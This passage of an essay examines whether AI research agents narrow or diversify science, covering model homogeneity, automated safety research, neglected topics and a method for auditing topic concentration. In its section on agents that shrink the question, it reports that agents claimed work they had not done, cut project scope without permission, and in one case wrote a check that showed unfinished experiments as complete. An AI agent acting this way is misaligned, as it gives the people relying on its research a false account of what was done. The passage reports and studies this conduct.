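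*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) partly answers this objection. It compared 23 models with people in 13 languages and found that the models' answers were more alike than people's in every language. Average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, so using several models recovers some variety. Tang and Yang found a similar pattern in research ideas. Ideas from different models were slightly further apart (0.570) than AI ideas in general, but still closer together than human papers.

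Similar research ideas can lead to different methods. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a study of agents that carry out whole research projects, describes them in its subtitle as "methodologically diverse". A field could therefore use a variety of methods to study the same few questions.

### Agents that shrink the question

A system can pick an excellent question and then answer an easier one. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on 15 unsolved problems, mostly from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. Each scientist described a follow-up to an earlier paper and set conditions for success. The agents had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit.

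None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, often because they reported work that the agent had not done. Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 attempts in detail. In 21, the agent had reduced the project's scope without permission by running fewer experiments, choosing an easier comparison or pursuing a narrower aim.

A study's scope can also shrink by accident. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings, but its program ran them at only one. Claude then wrote a checking program that used the same incomplete list of experiments, so the check showed all 41 listed experiments as finished.

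Lee and colleagues note that narrowing a project can be reasonable, and human scientists do it all the time. They did not have scientists attempt the same problems, so the study cannot show whether people would have narrowed them less often. The agents also didn't choose the questions, so the study is evidence about how they carry out research, not about what they would decide to study. It included only problems that an agent could work on entirely in code. Problems that require patients or fieldwork might give agents more reasons to cut corners.

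Unless an agent says clearly what it left out, the gap becomes harder to find than before, because the original question no longer looks open. Suppose residents ask whether short bursts of pollution cause asthma, but an agent compares asthma rates with annual average pollution levels because those data are online. If the paper's title mentions air pollution and asthma, a program like SGHA might later record the residents' question as addressed.

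### What automated safety research has shown

AI developers already use AI agents to study the safety of their own models, a field whose agenda the developers largely control. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

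All ten failures were measurable, so an agent could try a method, look at the score and try again. No such score exists for judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked language models to choose between the two proposals for safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human judges.

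The model's 60% score is weaker evidence than it looks. On 92 pairs, it means about 55 correct choices, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If several models take the test, the chance that at least one scores that high by luck is greater. Sarah Wang (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that newer models did no better in a November rerun, with two scoring near chance and one below it. The human score is also well short of 100%, so experts often disagree about which proposal is better.

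Together, these studies show that agents can make progress on safety problems that people have already defined and measured, and that models are currently poor at choosing between proposals. None of the studies tested whether automation will lead laboratories to neglect risks that are hard to measure, such as the gradual loss of human control over AI or the effects of depending on a chatbot for years.

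The inference also depends on what people do with the time and money that agents save. A laboratory might move its human researchers to the problems that agents handle badly, and hard-to-measure risks would get more attention than before. The personalised adviser in the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues was most useful when people divided the work this way. But a laboratory might judge its safety team by the number of problems solved, which would make agents working on measurable failures look like the best investment.

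An outsider could find out which of these is happening by comparing how a laboratory divided researchers' time and computing power before and after it began to use agents. The worry would have much better support if fewer people were working on hard-to-measure risks, in addition to those risks making up a smaller share of published papers.

### Reasons to expect more neglected research

Cheap research could make it possible to study questions that no funder would pay for. *AGON* (2026) describes a system that can start research from a few papers and one to three paragraphs about a topic. Sun, Ren and colleagues have used it in more than ten scientific fields, and expect that more people will be able to do research and "more questions can be asked". In their plan, people choose the questions and machines do most of the work. A patient with a rare illness could then begin a study without having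 to win a grant.

That would help most with questions that existing data can answer. An agent could analyse public air-quality records overnight, but it could not measure a burst of pollution where nobody has put a monitor. Research on itching in dialysis patients would still require a trial with patients, nurses and an ethics committee. Sun and colleagues show that their system can run in many fields, but they do not show that neglected groups have used it to answer their own questions.

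The best evidence that AI can redirect research towards neglected subjects comes from biology. In 2021 the AI system AlphaFold gave researchers predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins, including many whose structures nobody had determined by experiment. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on these proteins then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. They have so far found no similar change in early drug development.

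This fits with Hao and colleagues' finding that scientists use AI where data exist. AlphaFold supplied data on proteins whether or not they were popular with researchers. A funder who wants AI to help with neglected subjects, such as little-studied human genes, might therefore do better to pay for data on them than to ask a model for original ideas.

Developers can also tell a system to look for gaps, as Gharat and Komiyama do. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) adds that AI systems are free from the confirmation biases that make scientific communities miss promising directions. This seems too optimistic, because the systems learned from those communities' papers. A model has no career to protect, but it may still treat a topic as unimportant because its sources seldom mention it.

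Better models might change which questions scientists choose. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises theoretical work by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to stay in familiar areas by making work there easier. They pursue more novel research only when the AI becomes capable enough. If he is right, evidence from today's systems could be a poor guide to the effects of later ones. But more novel research may not be what patients or residents have asked for.

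Large organisations may also try a wider range of approaches than many small ones would between them. *If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) shows this with a simple model. Suppose there are two ways to treat a disease, one with a 30% chance of working and the other with a 25% chance. Two small firms that can each afford one experiment may both choose the first, which leaves the chance of a treatment at 30% because they succeed or fail together. A single firm that can afford two experiments has good reason to try both approaches, and if they are independent, the chance of a treatment rises to 47.5%.

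Data on drug development support the model. When firms each ran one more experiment on average, the diversity of biological targets rose by more than three standard deviations. A one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised the chance of at least one drug reaching human trials by about 26 percentage points.

Ten thousand people who each ask the same model for its most promising idea resemble the small firms, while a laboratory with ten thousand agents resembles the large firm and has a reason to give its agents different tasks. This advantage counts against the assumption that fewer decision-makers always means less variety.

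The advantage applies to different approaches to a problem that the organisation already wants to solve. Jeannot argues that national security and industrial competition shape the priorities of the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. Such a programme could sensibly try twenty approaches to a problem in quantum computing without ever considering itching in dialysis patients.

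### How to audit what a system chooses

Suppose a research institute runs 100 projects a year on four topics, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. It then introduces an AI system that helps choose and carry out projects. Output rises to 1,000 projects a year, and the shares become 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%.

One measure of concentration is the effective number of topics, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If the four topics had equal shares, the effective number would be 4. The original shares give 1 / (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 3.3. The new shares give 1.9, so the institute's research is about as concentrated as research split equally between two topics.

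Yet every topic has grown. The largest has gone from 40 projects to 700, and the smallest from 10 to 20. Whether the smallest topic is better off depends on what one is worried about:

| Worry | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will study the smallest topic | Its number of projects | 10 | 20 |
| The institute depends on too few topics | Effective number of topics | 3.3 | 1.9 |
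| Good results will get no follow-up | Its expected share of 50 follow-up grants | 5 | 1 |
| Readers will not notice the topic | Chance that 20 random papers include it | 88% | 33% |

For someone who needs an answer to a particular question, the number of projects on it matters most, and twenty adequate studies are better than ten. Growth in other topics does no harm unless they compete for something that can be scarce, such as grants, clinical trials, laboratory space or experts' time. The third row shows what happens if the institute can still fund only 50 follow-up grants and awards them in proportion to the number of projects. The smallest topic then loses four of its five grants, even though twice as many people or agents are working on it.

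The last row, which assumes that each project produces one paper, matters more when AI systems choose the next round of questions. AI-Supervisor keeps 20 papers and looks for limitations that at least three of them share. If those 20 were a random sample of the institute's papers, the chance of including three or more on the smallest topic would fall from 32% to less than 1%. But the system selects papers that match the user's interest, so someone who asked about the smallest topic would still find papers on it. The risk of missing that topic is greater when the user asks about the whole field and lets the system pick the topic.

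The effective number of topics helps detect herding, but it barely changes when a small topic disappears. If the smallest topic's 2% of projects moved to the third topic, the smallest would have none left, and the effective number would fall only from 1.86 to 1.85. An auditor looking for undone science should therefore count the projects on each neglected question rather than rely on a single figure for the whole portfolio.

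The result also depends on how the auditor defines the topics. If the auditor treats all research on heart disease as one topic, the audit cannot show that every study enrolled only men. The institute should define the topics before it sees the system's output, and take some of them from outside sources, such as patients' priorities or a regulator's list of missing data.

Counting the questions on each topic at several stages helps show where they are lost. If the system proposes 100 questions on the smallest topic and the ranking step rejects 98, better prompts for generating ideas will not solve the problem. The institute should keep the rejected questions and the reasons for rejecting them, and occasionally ask experts to review a random sample. It could also run a few projects that people chose without the system, and check whether their questions increasingly differ from the system's.

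Finally, somebody should compare each finished project with the question it was meant to answer. If agents shrank the question in a third of the projects, roughly as in the attempts that Lee and colleagues examined, only about 13 of the 20 projects on the smallest topic would address what people had asked. That might still be more than before the system arrived, depending on how many of the original ten projects had kept to their question.
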